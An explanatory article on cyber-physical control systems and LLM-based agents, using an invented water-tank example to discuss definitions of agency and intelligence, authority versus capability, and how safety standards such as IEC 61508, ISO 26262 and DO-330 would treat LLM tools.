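# Autonomous software agents in the development and operation of cyber-physical systems

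## Cyber-physical systems, and how they are built and run

In a cyber-physical system, software reads sensors and drives actuators to control a physical process. Engineers call the process or machine under control the plant, whether it is a refinery or the brakes of a car. The term "cyber-physical system" dates from about 2006. Törngren (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Systems and Digitalization*, applies it to everything from pacemakers to national power grids, and notes that such systems existed before the name but have grown in scale and capability.

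The *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a cyber-physical system as one that combines computation, communication, sensing and actuation with a physical system to perform functions in which timing matters. Measurements flow from the physical world into the software, decisions flow within the software, and actions flow back out and change the physical state. Under the framework, a system qualifies if it has the decision flow and at least one of the other two. A flood-warning station that measures a river and decides when to sound an alarm would qualify, even though it doesn't act on the river. People can be the controller or a partner in control, users, or the thing that the system measures and acts on, such as a patient with a pacemaker.

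### One turn of the control loop

In an invented example, a water tank holds 100 cubic metres and has a safe limit of 90. An inlet can bring in 2 cubic metres a minute, and a pump drains the tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs its control code in a repeating cycle, sets the pump's speed. The operators want to keep the volume at 80 cubic metres.

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) breaks such a loop into parts that match the tank's. ("Operational technology" is the common industrial name for computing that monitors or controls physical equipment.) A sensor measures a physical property and sends the reading to the controller. Here, a gauge reports the depth, and the PLC uses it to calculate a volume of 81. The controller compares the reading with the set point, or target value, and computes a command. The actuator, here the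 pump motor, carries out the command. The water falls a little, the next reading reflects the fall, and the cycle starts again. Engineers call this a closed loop because the result of each action comes back as an input to the next.

The computation in the middle is often quite short. A common form is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, and its proportional part for the tank could be:

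pump rate = 2 + 0.5 × (volume − 80), in cubic metres a minute

At 80 the pump removes exactly what a fully open inlet brings in, and at 81 it removes half a cubic metre a minute more. The integral part adds a correction that grows while an error persists, and the derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing.

If the pump stops when the volume is 80 and the inlet is fully open, the volume after *t* minutes is 80 + 2*t*, so the water reaches the safe limit in 5 minutes and the tank overflows in 10. The PLC correctly keeps computing higher pump rates, but they have no effect because the pump, which is the loop's actuator, has stopped. Any remedy, human or automatic, has to take effect within those minutes.

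Real plants often have a remedy in the ordinary control code. In *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, Skogestad (2026) gives the example of a separator tank that receives oil and gas from a well. A level controller holds the liquid steady by moving the outflow valve. If the valve is fully open and the level keeps rising, a second level controller with a higher set point takes over and reduces the feed. The equivalent here would be a rule that throttles the inlet once the volume passes, say, 85. Skogestad builds this from PID controllers and simple selectors that pass on the larger or smaller of several signals. The design is a useful baseline for judging any claim that a plant needs more sophisticated control.

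### The inner loop and the supervisory layer

*Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (2023) describes three layers of control in a modern chemical plant. At the top, an optimiser selects economically good set points every few hours or days. A supervisory controller below it steers the plant towards them, usually by predicting the plant's behaviour from a model. At the bottom, a regulatory layer adjusts valves and motors within seconds. This bottom layer is the inner loop, the fast controller that keeps the plant stable. The supervisory layer is whatever sets the inner loop's targets, limits and modes, and can be software or a person at a screen.

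Control speeds vary widely between plants. NIST gives a range from milliseconds to minutes for control loops, and describes control centres that poll remote sites every 5 or 60 seconds and send new set points as needed. In chemical processes, even the lowest control layer can be slower. In the simulated plant of *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), the regulatory layer takes 41 measurements and adjusts 11 valves and a stirrer once every 36 seconds. An interlock, an automatic cut-off, halts the plant if it crosses a limit. A language model sits above both and can switch on additional control functions while the plant runs.

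The layers run at different speeds because two controllers that adjust the same process at about the same pace react to each other's half-finished corrections. *A Comparative Study of Distributed Feedback Optimizing Control Architectures* (2024) gives five as the minimum ratio of the upper loop's time constant to the lower loop's. A time constant is the time a loop needs to remove about 63 per cent of an error. The pump rule above has a time constant of 2 minutes, so a supervisor that continually adjusts the target should have one of at least 10 minutes. That is twice as long as the water takes to reach the limit after a pump failure, so the response to a failure has to come from something faster than routine supervision.

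### How they differ from office software

A late response from an office program is annoying, but one from a controller can be as bad as a wrong response because the plant's state has changed in the meantime. NIST lists real-time response among the main differences between operational technology and ordinary information technology. Another is that rebooting, the usual fix for office software, may be unacceptable when a process has to keep running. Operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead.

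Cyber-physical systems can also cause harm that no command can reverse, such as spilled water or a crushed hand, while an office system can restore a deleted file from a backup. Human safety therefore comes first and the process second, whereas an office system would put its data first.

According to NIST, operational technology typically lasts 10 to 15 years, and some systems last more than 20, compared with three to five years for office components. Many of these systems run on software that the vendor no longer supports. Updating them is slow because both the vendor and the plant's owner have to test each change thoroughly, and the owner may then have to revalidate the system.

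In regulated systems the burden can be even heavier. *Bridging the Stakeholder Domains that Produce Cyber-physical Systems* (Robinson, Akerkar and colleagues, 2025) says that adding a new technology usually means recertifying the whole system, sometimes at prohibitive expense. Its example is a nuclear plant certified to withstand a once-in-1,000-years earthquake. According to the paper, the plant's safety experts would rather add no security patches than pay for a new certification. The paper gives no cost figures and is arguing for more research on the problem, but its account is consistent with NIST's. Much of the cost of a change comes from showing that it is safe, and writing the code faster does little to reduce that part.

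### Hazards, safety functions and integrity levels

A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. For the tank, it is a volume above 90. Harm follows only if the inlet stays open long enough for the water to spill and the water lands on somebody or something it can damage. A safety function is a separate mechanism that brings the plant to a safe state whatever the main controller does. NIST describes the usual design as sensors, a logic unit and final elements such as valves, which act when a reading crosses a fixed threshold. The tank could have a float switch at 90 that closes a separate shut-off valve on the inlet through its own relay. The valve would then have 5 minutes to close before the tank overflowed. Plants traditionally kept such equipment physically and logically separate from the control system, so that one fault could not disable both. Some newer designs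 let the two communicate.

A safety integrity level, or SIL, specifies how reliable the safety function has to be, on a scale from 1 to 4 defined by the functional safety standard IEC 61508. A SIL 1 function that is rarely needed fails between one time in 10 and one time in 100 when it is needed. Each higher level divides that failure rate by ten, so a SIL 4 function fails between one time in 10,000 and one in 100,000. Suppose the tank's pump fails once a year with the inlet open, and nobody steps in. A SIL 2 shut-off, which fails between one time in 100 and one in 1,000, would let the tank overflow about once in 100 to 1,000 years. The SIL rates only the safety function, not the PLC's pump code or anything that gives the PLC its targets.

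### From requirements to updates, and back

Work on such a system begins with requirements, for example that the tank must never hold more than 90 cubic metres. In the design stage, engineers choose the pump and sensors and decide how to divide the work between the controller and the safety function. They then write the control code and test it against a simulation. During commissioning, they install the equipment, calibrate it and run it with real water. After that, operators monitor the plant, and someone occasionally updates the software.

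Engineers test a controller in stages. They first run a model of the controller against a model of the plant, then the actual code against the model plant, and then the actual controller hardware against a simulated plant. The last stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, lets them repeatedly test how the controller responds when a pump stops, without stopping a real pump.

*A Model-Driven Digital Twin for the Systematic Improvement of DevOps Pipelines* (2026) defines a digital twin as a virtual representation of a system that stays continuously synchronised with the real one. Engineers use twins to monitor, predict and optimise, though many twins are still built ad hoc, according to *A Model-Centric DevOps Architecture for DEVS-Based Digital Twin Simulation Services* (2026). A twin of the tank could be little more than a running total of inflow minus outflow, corrected by live readings.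 If it predicts 80 and the gauge shows 82, the pump may be wearing out and delivering less than the PLC commands, or the gauge may have drifted. Strictly, a plant that does not exist yet can have only a simulator, but people use the word "twin" for both.

Engineers have long drawn development as a V, with design running down one side, testing up the other, and deployment at the end. Castro, Mosterman and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in the Operation and Design of Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems*, add operation as a third stroke, because models are now also used after deployment, for instance to predict when a part will fail. For systems that reconfigure themselves in service, they close the diagram into a triangle, in which operation leads back to design and testing. They work at MathWorks, which sells modelling software, so they have an interest in models being needed at every stage.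 However, the merging of development and operation they describe has causes that don't depend on the company's products.

Manufacturers can now change a machine's software after selling it, by sending updates over a network. Developers therefore keep working on a system while it is in use, and they use data from its operation to decide what to change next. Software companies call this way of working DevOps, from development and operations. Törngren adapts it to safety by giving each software release its own safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe. *Cyber-Physical Systems*, a chapter of the 2025 vision from the European computing network HiPEAC, calls for feedback from running systems to go straight to developers.

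Katapara and Sharma (2025), in *Embedded DevOps*, reviewed 20 academic and industrial sources on software built into hardware products. They found that, in practice, continuous integration, in which a server automatically builds and tests every code change, was reasonably mature, but continuous delivery, in which tested changes also go out to the machines, was rare. The obstacles were limited access to hardware, weak means of rolling back bad updates, and certification requirements. Most of the sources date from 2023 or earlier, so the review may understate how common continuous delivery has become. A finding less likely to be out of date comes from interviews across ten organisations, in which several companies reported that their simulators and physical equipment behaved differently. Passing a test on a digital twin is evidence about the plant only to the extent that the two match, and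 somebody has to check that on the plant.

### A language model with tools

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text, a fragment at a time, in response to an input. On its own it can't read a gauge or open a valve. An agent is roughly a program that pursues goals by choosing actions based on what it observes. To turn a model into an agent, engineers wrap it in an ordinary program that gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as "read the volume", "run the simulation", "edit the control code" or "change the set point". The model replies with a request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The wrapper runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final answer or the wrapper reaches a limit. With the tank, the model might request a reading and get 80, request another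 a minute later and get 82, request the pump's status and get "stopped", then request that the inlet close. Whether the inlet closes depends on the wrapper and the equipment connected to it. If the agent has no tool for the inlet, it can only report the problem.

In a running plant, the model usually belongs in the supervisory layer. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, describe an inner loop that works at millisecond rates and a model that resets the loop's parameters every few seconds or minutes, with the last values staying in force between calls. The model can produce different outputs from the same input, and an output can be plausible but wrong. Its outputs are also always somewhat out of date. If a call takes 30 seconds while the tank is filling, the volume is a cubic metre higher by the time the answer arrives. If the call fails, the old set point remains, which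 is harmless while the pump works but doesn't help once it has stopped. Du and Chan argue that the system can remain stable, within some margin, if the inner loop tolerates disturbances and the model's errors stay within bounds. They offer this as a design template, not a theorem, so the engineers of each plant would have to establish both conditions.

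## What makes a program a highly intelligent agent

Computer scientists have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions and suspected that each grew out of the examples its inventor had in mind. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that the terms still have no agreed definitions. "Agent" can therefore refer to a thermostat or to a program that rewrites a plant's control code.

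### What counts as an agent

In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed four properties of an agent, which do not include learning. An agent has autonomy, so it works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions. It is reactive, responding in time to changes in its environment, and pro-active, taking the initiative towards a goal. It also has social ability, exchanging messages with people or other agents.

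Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, distinguishes agents from intelligent agents. An agent is any computer system that can act autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives, so every control system qualifies. An intelligent agent must also be flexible, by which he means reactive, pro-active and social. In his view, it is easy to write a program that pursues a goal or one that reacts to events, but hard to write one that balances the two. A program isn't flexible if it pursues its goal without reacting to events, for example by keeping a tank's inlet open to finish a 20-minute filling sequence after the pump has failed.

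Franklin and Graesser define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't meet this definition because its output doesn't normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. A thermostat does meet it, which they accept as a risk of having a definition at all. Whether a program is an agent depends on how it is connected to its environment rather than on what it computes. The pump rule from the tank example is an agent when a PLC runs it, but not when a laptop runs the same code on a file of last week's volumes.

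*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) gives definitions intended to be usable by a regulator. It defines a system as autonomous if it makes its own decisions and acts on them without human supervision or control. An autonomous software agent also balances long-term objectives against the need to respond to changes. A rational agent is structured in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions, which lets an investigator find out why it did something. In the paper's example, a speeding car may have the wrong speed limit in its data, or may have computed that speeding was the only way to avoid a crash. Similarly, a tank agent might let the water rise because its gauge was stuck or because it was saving electricity, and a new gauge would help only in the first case.

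A rational agent in this sense needn't be inventive. In *Janus*, Jarvis, Jarvis and colleagues (2019) designed such agents for power substations. In their scenario, a circuit breaker detects a fault current and opens. The agents for that power line check whether two switches further along detected it too. Neither did, so the fault must lie between the breaker and the first switch. The agents open that switch, and a higher-level team restores power to the customers beyond it through routes that engineers defined in advance. The agents have goals and choose how to meet them, but only from plans that people wrote, which Jarvis and colleagues argue is often enough.

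Sifakis and Harel (2022) set a much stricter standard in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. They require five functions: perception, which turns raw signals such as images into recognised objects; reflection, which builds a model of the situation; goal management, which selects compatible goals; planning; and knowledge management, which can add new concepts and goals. Thermostats and lifts need none of these, so Sifakis and Harel call them automated rather than autonomous.

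### Five hard cases

The thermostat and the pump rule respond to a reading in a fixed way. A model-predictive controller instead uses an internal model of the plant to simulate many sequences of commands, then picks the one that best meets its objective while staying within the limits. It carries out the first command and repeats the calculation with a new reading.

Suppose electricity will be expensive for ten minutes, starting ten minutes from now, and the tank's controller has to keep the volume at or below 85 cubic metres. Ten minutes without pumping adds 20 cubic metres. The controller could pump 3.5 cubic metres a minute until the price rises, which lowers the volume from 80 to 65, and then switch the pump off and let the volume climb to 85. Nobody gave it 65 as a target, but the only plans it can produce are sequences of pump rates.

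The fourth case is a cooling optimiser for a data centre, trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The reward might rise as energy use falls and drop sharply if the servers overheat. Some optimisers estimate the long-run reward of several settings and choose the one with the highest estimate. Others choose a setting directly from the readings and, once training stops, are very elaborate versions of the pump rule.

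The fifth is an LLM agent, a language model in a tool-calling wrapper. Here is how the five cases fare under six definitions:

| Definition | Thermostat | Pump rule | Model-predictive controller | Cooling optimiser | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent, Franklin and Graesser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while running |
| Intelligent agent, Wooldridge | No | No | Partly | Partly | If it can take the initiative |
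| Rational agent, Fisher and colleagues | No | No | If the description helps | If the description helps | If the description helps |
| Autonomous agent, Sifakis and Harel | No | No | Partly | Partly | Largely |
| Agent that deliberates with a model | No | No | Yes | If it compares options | Uncertain |
| Prompt-and-response component | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Most of these authors explicitly classify only the thermostat, and the other entries come from applying their wording. Fisher and colleagues, for example, grant that a thermostat makes decisions and that one could ascribe a goal to it, but they see no benefit in ascribing one because its behaviour is so simple.

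The fifth definition comes from *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), which treats a thermostat as an agent only in a broad, metaphorical sense. It defines genuine agency as using a model to evaluate the outcomes of possible actions and choosing the best. Model-predictive controllers, which chemical plants have used for decades, do this. An LLM agent is much more versatile but may or may not meet the definition, because the wrapper doesn't guarantee that the LLM compares outcomes before it requests a tool.

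*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications* uses the last definition, under which an agent is any component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools. A program that only summarises alarm logs would qualify, but none of the four controllers would. Commercial usage can be even looser. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) examines how businesses use the term and defines agentic AI as a way of delivering multi-step AI tools in a company, with no special emphasis on autonomy.

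LLM agents also show less initiative than their reputation suggests. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) points out that most of them start work in response to an external trigger, such as a request or a schedule, however sophisticated the steps that follow. An LLM agent that an engineer calls to investigate an alarm is reactive in this sense. To be proactive, it would have to monitor the tank continuously and decide for itself when something needed investigating.

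### What "highly intelligent" could add

A system can have a high degree of agency without being highly intelligent. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) measures agency by how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how long it persists with a goal. A thermostat would score high on all three. "Highly intelligent" must therefore refer to some further property, and there are several candidates.

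Breadth of tasks is a sign of intelligence only if it extends beyond the tasks that somebody programmed one by one. A PLC that runs 500 control loops does many things, but an engineer programmed each of them. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a system's scope from its level of autonomy. A vacuum cleaner that avoids obstacles and also schedules its cleaning around its owner's day has more scope than one that only avoids obstacles. *Validity Is What You Need* quotes OpenAI researchers who include complex goals and environments in their definition of "agenticness".

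**Length of plans.** A program's ability to recover from mistakes is better evidence of intelligence than the length of its plans. A model-predictive controller that looks a day ahead in one-minute steps plans 1,440 moves, but all of them are pump rates. Dealing with a failed pump may take only two steps, checking the pump and closing the inlet. Long plans demand more when the steps are of different kinds and some of them fail. If each of 50 steps independently has a 99 per cent chance of success and nothing corrects the failures, the whole plan succeeds only about 61 per cent of the time. A program that reliably completes such plans must therefore be recovering from its mistakes.

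Wooldridge notes that when an ordinary program meets a situation its designer did not anticipate, it crashes at best and causes loss of life at worst. Suppose the tank's gauge sticks at 80 while the pump wears out and delivers only 1.5 cubic metres a minute. With the inlet fully open, the water rises by half a cubic metre a minute and reaches 90 in 20 minutes, while the pump rule keeps commanding a rate of 2. An LLM agent with access to a flow meter on the outlet might compare the two instruments and find the discrepancy without being told to.

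Whether an event is unforeseen depends partly on what the designers did. If an engineer had written a rule comparing the gauge with the flow meter, a few lines of code would catch the same fault. In practice, the criterion is whether the agent can find a good response that nobody wrote for it. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, thinks current agents are useful mainly in digital environments and are still far from reliable in the physical world, where unforeseen situations are common.

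**Learning in service.** The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics lists learning among the necessary properties of an intelligent system, along with adaptability, robustness, abstraction and reasonable behaviour in new circumstances, according to *Underpinning and Advancing Cognitive Engineering of Intellectualized Cyber-Physical Systems* (Horváth, 2023). Wooldridge, however, notes that learning is undesirable in some applications. A routine that slowly adjusts the 0.5 in the pump rule is learning in service, but nobody would call it highly intelligent. Conversely, the language model in an LLM agent usually stays fixed between updates, yet the agent can handle problems it has never met. Learning does matter for safety, because it changes the program after testing, and the test results may not fully apply to the changed program.

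**New subgoals at run time.** The substation agents choose among goals and plans that people wrote. Sifakis describes a more open-ended agent, which monitors its own condition and, when something it needs is missing, sets itself the task of restoring it. A self-driving car with an outdated map, for instance, would take on the goal of updating the map. An LLM agent told to hold the tank at 80 might similarly adopt the subgoal of reducing the inflow, and then that of finding out who can close a jammed valve. Unlike the model-predictive controller's 65, these subgoals involve actions of a new kind. They also make it harder to specify what the agent should do, which *Superintelligence Safety* (Kaindl and Ferdigg, 2019) treats as a requirements engineering problem.

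Sifakis and Harel combine several of these candidates in what they call broad intelligence. It means using knowledge to adapt to complex, unpredictable environments, including by managing changing goals that may conflict. Their test is whether an agent could replace a person in a large organisation without a human tester being able to tell. This test is very demanding for an agent that controls a water tank, since most operators would be content with one that handled faults well, even if it was obviously a machine.

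### Ladders of intelligence

Other researchers place systems on a scale. Horváth lists five levels of "system intellect": reflexive, imperative, adaptive, autonomous and cognitive. Wang, Plataniotis and colleagues had already defined the same five levels in *On Autonomous Systems* (2019).

In their scheme, reflexive behaviour is a wired response to a stimulus, such as the tank's float switch closing the shut-off valve. Imperative behaviour is a stored routine that starts with an event, a timer or an interrupt, such as a pump test at six every morning. Adaptive behaviour adjusts to circumstances within scenarios that designers set out in advance, and includes feedback control. An autonomous system pursues goals by means it works out for itself, and Wang and colleagues call this level "highly intelligent". A cognitive system can also draw general rules from what it observes, for example that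 the pump delivers less when the water is muddy.

Wang and colleagues also sort systems by whether their inputs and outputs are constant or varied, and place those with varied inputs and outputs at the autonomous level. Taken literally, this criterion would make the pump rule highly intelligent, since both its input (volume) and its output (pump rate) vary, but their definition of adaptive behaviour puts the rule one level lower. The classification is therefore too imprecise to settle a disputed case. Their claim that machine intelligence had been stuck at the adaptive level for 60 years also predates LLM agents.

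Horváth also sorts cyber-physical systems into generations by what they can cope with, a scale that is easier to apply than his first. First-generation systems regulate and tune themselves, but typically handle only changes that their designers anticipated. Second-generation systems are meant to handle unanticipated changes, such as anomalies outside the intended operating range. Later generations would extend their own functions and eventually reproduce themselves. Horváth and his colleagues at Delft stopped pursuing general system intelligence because nobody could define it well, and settled for "smartness", a specific and local ability that in his view also implies human involvement in decisions.

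### Is it intelligence or authority that matters?

Some people argue that none of this matters much for safety, because harm depends on an agent's authority, not its intelligence. An agent's authority is what it is both permitted and technically able to change without further human action.

Suppose a programmer types a minus sign instead of a plus in the pump rule, so that the pump slows down as the water rises. If the volume starts at 81 and the inlet is fully open, the pump stops after about 2.8 minutes, with the volume at 84. The water reaches the safe limit three minutes later. This program has little or no intelligence, but it controls the pump. An LLM agent that can only read the gauge can't move any water, although it could still mislead an operator who can.

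Sifakis lists authority and reasoning ability as separate attributes of an agent. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that a machine's ability to administer medication doesn't give it permission to do so in a clinic. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) recommends closer scrutiny for agents that can do riskier things, such as running code or altering permissions. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that danger doesn't simply increase with capability, and that even limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions.

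Intelligence changes what an agent can do with the same permissions. A script with permission to edit a tank's control code makes the edits its author wrote, whereas an LLM agent with that permission could write any program that the tank's programmable logic controller will run, including ones that the person who granted the permission did not anticipate.

Intelligence also makes testing less conclusive. The pump rule is a straight line, so a few readings establish what it will compute at any volume. An LLM agent that makes ten calls, choosing among four tools each time, has 4¹⁰ (over a million) possible sequences of calls, even before counting the different inputs it could give each tool. It may also respond differently when the same situation recurs. Passing a thousand tests would be reassuring, but would cover only a tiny part of what the agent might do.

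Sifakis and Harel make a related argument about hazards, citing a list of 176 types for autonomous vehicles to show that engineers can't prepare for each one separately. This supports the reply only in part, because many of those hazards come from the complexity of roads, and a less intelligent vehicle would face them too. It might even do worse, just as the pump rule does worse than a competent LLM agent when the gauge sticks. A more intelligent agent with the same authority can prevent some accidents and cause others.

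*ARC* supports the reply less than it first seems to. It holds that the distinction between capability and permission becomes more critical as capability increases, and that more autonomous robots should need more evidence for authorisation. But its levels of autonomy largely reflect how far a robot can act before a person observes or intervenes, which has more to do with authority than with intelligence.

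Which side is right depends on how narrow the agent's authority is. Suppose an agent can only set the pump between 1 and 3 cubic metres a minute. The worst it can do is hold the pump at 1. The volume then rises by at most 1 cubic metre a minute, so it takes at least ten minutes to go from 80 to 90. An engineer can work that out without knowing anything else about the agent and choose a shut-off valve accordingly. If the agent can edit the control code, it can make the PLC do anything the PLC is capable of. The engineer then has to consider what the agent is likely to write, so its intelligence matters a great deal.

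### A working definition

The simplest option is to follow Wooldridge and call anything an agent if it chooses actions towards a goal based on what it observes. Even the thermostat and the pump rule are agents in this sense, so calling a program an agent does not imply that it is intelligent.

An agent is highly intelligent if, across many kinds of task, it can form its own subgoals at run time and find workable plans for situations for which nobody has written a response. It does not have to learn while operating, and its plans can be short. Whether it is highly intelligent does not depend on how much authority it has.

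The model-predictive controller and the cooling optimiser don't qualify, because each does one kind of task with a fixed set of commands. The substation agents don't qualify either, because people wrote all their plans. An LLM agent qualifies if its model is good enough and its wrapper lets the model choose the steps. An agent with the same model would not qualify if its wrapper used the model only to fill in one field of a maintenance form. Engineers could test a candidate on a simulated tank by introducing faults that neither its code nor its instructions mention, and counting how often it keeps the volume below 90. To test for breadth, they would have to repeat the test with quite different tasks, such as diagnosing the pump or rewriting its control code.

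## How a deciding agent differs from a development tool

Engineers have used programs to write control code for decades. *An Introduction to Intelligent Agents* (Herrmann, 2014) draws the usual distinction between tools and agents. The user ultimately causes whatever conventional software does, which makes the software "merely a tool", while an agent controls its own actions. This distinction is hard to apply in an engineering office because an engineer starts both the compiler and the LLM agent, and both then work unattended. It is easier to ask who made each individual choice.

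### Three tests for a decision

A program has made a decision that affects the system if a choice that changes the plant's behaviour, or the code that governs it, passes three tests:

1. The specification left the choice open.
2. The program made the choice.
3. The choice took effect without a further human act.

"Specification" here means everything that people fixed beforehand, including any models or source code they gave the program. The tank must never hold more than 90 cubic metres, but that requirement leaves open the volume at which the control code starts to throttle the inlet. A threshold of 85 would work and 88 might too, so whoever picks the number makes a decision. A human act counts only if the person could have refused the choice, so pressing the button that starts a nightly build does not count. Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, similarly distinguish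 carrying out a change from having the authority to accept it, which for them means accepting the remaining risk.

A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, makes thousands of choices that nobody looks at, such as the order of instructions. The programming language allows these choices only if the pump rule still computes the same rate, so they rarely matter to the plant. However, CASS (2023), a guide for assessors who apply IEC 61508, warns that optimising compilers tend to remove code that seems to have no function, which could be a defensive check. A compiler that deletes a test for impossible gauge readings comes close to making a decision.

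Some code generators start from a control model. An engineer draws the pump rule as a block diagram and simulates it, and the generator turns the diagram into code. In a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, researchers found that only a few commercial development tools had passed qualification, aviation's formal approval. A generator has almost nothing left to decide under the conditions for qualification, which included producing a simple sequence of calls to a hand-written, fully verified library and producing no code after a failure.

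A code-completion assistant that suggests "85" while an engineer is typing makes a choice that the specification left open, but the number has no effect until the engineer accepts it. Acceptance may take a single keystroke, and it is a weak safeguard if the engineer doesn't think about the number.

An agent that proposes a change for review also fails the third test. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb et al., 2026) describes an assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the supplier AUMOVIO for developing car software. Its three tools generate code, edit it and verify it against coding rules. Developers can run the verification tool themselves on any code, because a model is badly placed to judge whether code it wrote needs scrutiny. In a two-week pilot, nine developers reported using the verification tool most.

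Suppose an agent finds that the tank's pump is wearing out, decides to throttle the inlet at 82, merges the new code and loads it onto the PLC. Nobody else chose 82 or had a chance to refuse it. This agent passes all three tests, even if it uses the same language model as the assistant that only proposes changes.

### How safety standards grade tools

A faulty tool can put a defect into a product or fail to reveal one that is already there. IEC 61508 uses this difference to classify "offline support tools", which cannot directly influence the safety-related system while it runs. The current edition, from 2010, predates language models, and the last column below applies its definitions to them.

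| Class | What an error in the tool can do | Conventional example | LLM counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Nothing to the executable code | Text editor | Assistant that drafts requirements |
| T2 | Leave a defect undetected | Static analyser | Agent that writes tests |
| T3 | Put a defect into the executable code | Optimising compiler | Agent that writes code |

For T2 and T3 tools, CASS expects documentation that clearly defines the tool's behaviour, an assessment of how the tool could fail, and measures against those failures. A T3 tool also needs evidence from successful past use or from tests that it conforms to its specification. Each new version has to qualify again, though evidence from an earlier version can sometimes count.

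These rules cover only safety-related software. The tank's pump rule has no safety integrity level, so an agent could write it without tool qualification. If the owner replaced the float switch's relay with a small safety PLC, these rules would apply to whatever wrote that PLC's code.

In *IEC 61508*, a talk from the testing company UL Solutions, El-Sayed (2024) criticises the current scheme because a T1 tool needs no risk analysis even if its errors would affect safety. An LLM that drafts requirements would therefore escape scrutiny, although a wrong requirement can lead to faulty code just as a compiler bug can. He also objects that the demands on T2 and T3 tools do not rise with the safety integrity level (SIL). The draft third edition he presents would change this. A code generator for a SIL 3 function would need the lowest of four confidence levels if its user can detect errors directly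 in its output, and the third level if not.

The car industry's ISO 26262 standard similarly assigns each tool a confidence level, from TCL1 to TCL3, based on whether an error in the tool could affect safety and how likely somebody is to prevent or detect it. A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification.

Aviation has five tool qualification levels, with TQL-1 the strictest. Rapita Systems' *RTCA DO-330/EUROCAE ED-215* explains that the software standard DO-178C determines when a tool needs qualification and DO-330 covers how to do it. The level depends on how critical the aircraft software is and on whether the tool could insert an error or only miss one. Developers need to qualify a tool only if they use it to replace, reduce or automate a required step and do not verify its output. A qualified code generator can spare them manual unit tests and code reviews. *A Practical Implementation of Customized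 Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) warns that the burden of qualification can cancel out the time automation saves.

All of these schemes were developed with tools like compilers in mind. They assume that someone can describe what the tool does and how it is likely to fail, and that the tool will keep behaving as it did in testing. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, made the second assumption explicit by requiring a qualified tool to give "the same output for the same input data".

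### Can an LLM agent qualify as a tool?

The case against it runs as follows:

1. A tool can qualify only if it has a fixed function, repeatable output and known failure modes.
2. An LLM agent has no fixed function.
3. Its output is not repeatable.
4. Nobody knows all its failure modes.
5. Therefore, an LLM agent cannot qualify as a tool.

If the opening premise is true, the conclusion follows from it and any one of the next three. But the opening premise overstates what regulators have required, at least on repeatability. An FAA order interpreted determinism as the "ability to determine correctness of the output from the tool". Even a tool with erratic output could meet that standard if people can check the output. Companies told the FAA's researchers that they did not know how to demonstrate determinism in the strict sense, and the researchers concluded that nobody could realistically test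 for it.

The claim about fixed function is true of an agent that can request any tool in any order. It is less true of AUMOVIO's generation tool, which always writes the body of one function from a given signature, documentation and requirements. An engineer can document that task but not which code the model will write, whereas the manual of a block-diagram generator can specify the code for every block. Qualification would therefore have to rest on a success rate. Alenezi (2026) argues in *From Determinism to Delegation* that correctness becomes statistical for agents, and that a 94 per cent success rate may be fine in one setting and unusable in another.

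To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model makes an error in fewer than one task in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 representative tasks in a row without an error. The tester has to start again with each new version of the model, and Alenezi points out that providers may update the model an agent uses. A company can prevent such updates by running a model whose weights it holds itself, as Zinovyeva and colleagues did for some of their comparisons.

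There is good evidence that the models' output varies. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) found that the same instruction produced programs that differed significantly in correctness and structure between requests. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) reports that results can differ even under settings intended to prevent this, partly because servers process requests in changing batches. It also cites methods that remove some of these causes, so the premise that output varies applies to the way people usually run the models and may not hold for a carefully controlled installation.

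However, repeatability is less useful with an LLM than with a compiler. A compiler that translates one comparison correctly will almost certainly translate the next one correctly, but an LLM that gives the same answer to the same prompt may still write a different program when an engineer rewords the requirement. An agent's input also includes the results of its tool calls, so if it reads live data, the same input may never recur.

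It is also only partly true that development tools have known failure modes and LLMs do not. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model wrote Java controllers for three published case studies, with ten independent single attempts at each. All ten programs for a ground robot contained the same clash with a reserved word, and all ten for a chemical detector failed to compile. Failures this regular could be listed as known faults. Compilers also have undiscovered bugs, but a programmer who learns of one can usually avoid the construct that triggers it. With an LLM, nobody may know which feature of a requirement led to the mistake, and therefore what to avoid.

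The argument therefore holds for a general-purpose agent that writes safety-related code nobody checks. For a frozen model with one narrow task, it mostly shows that qualification would be slow and costly.

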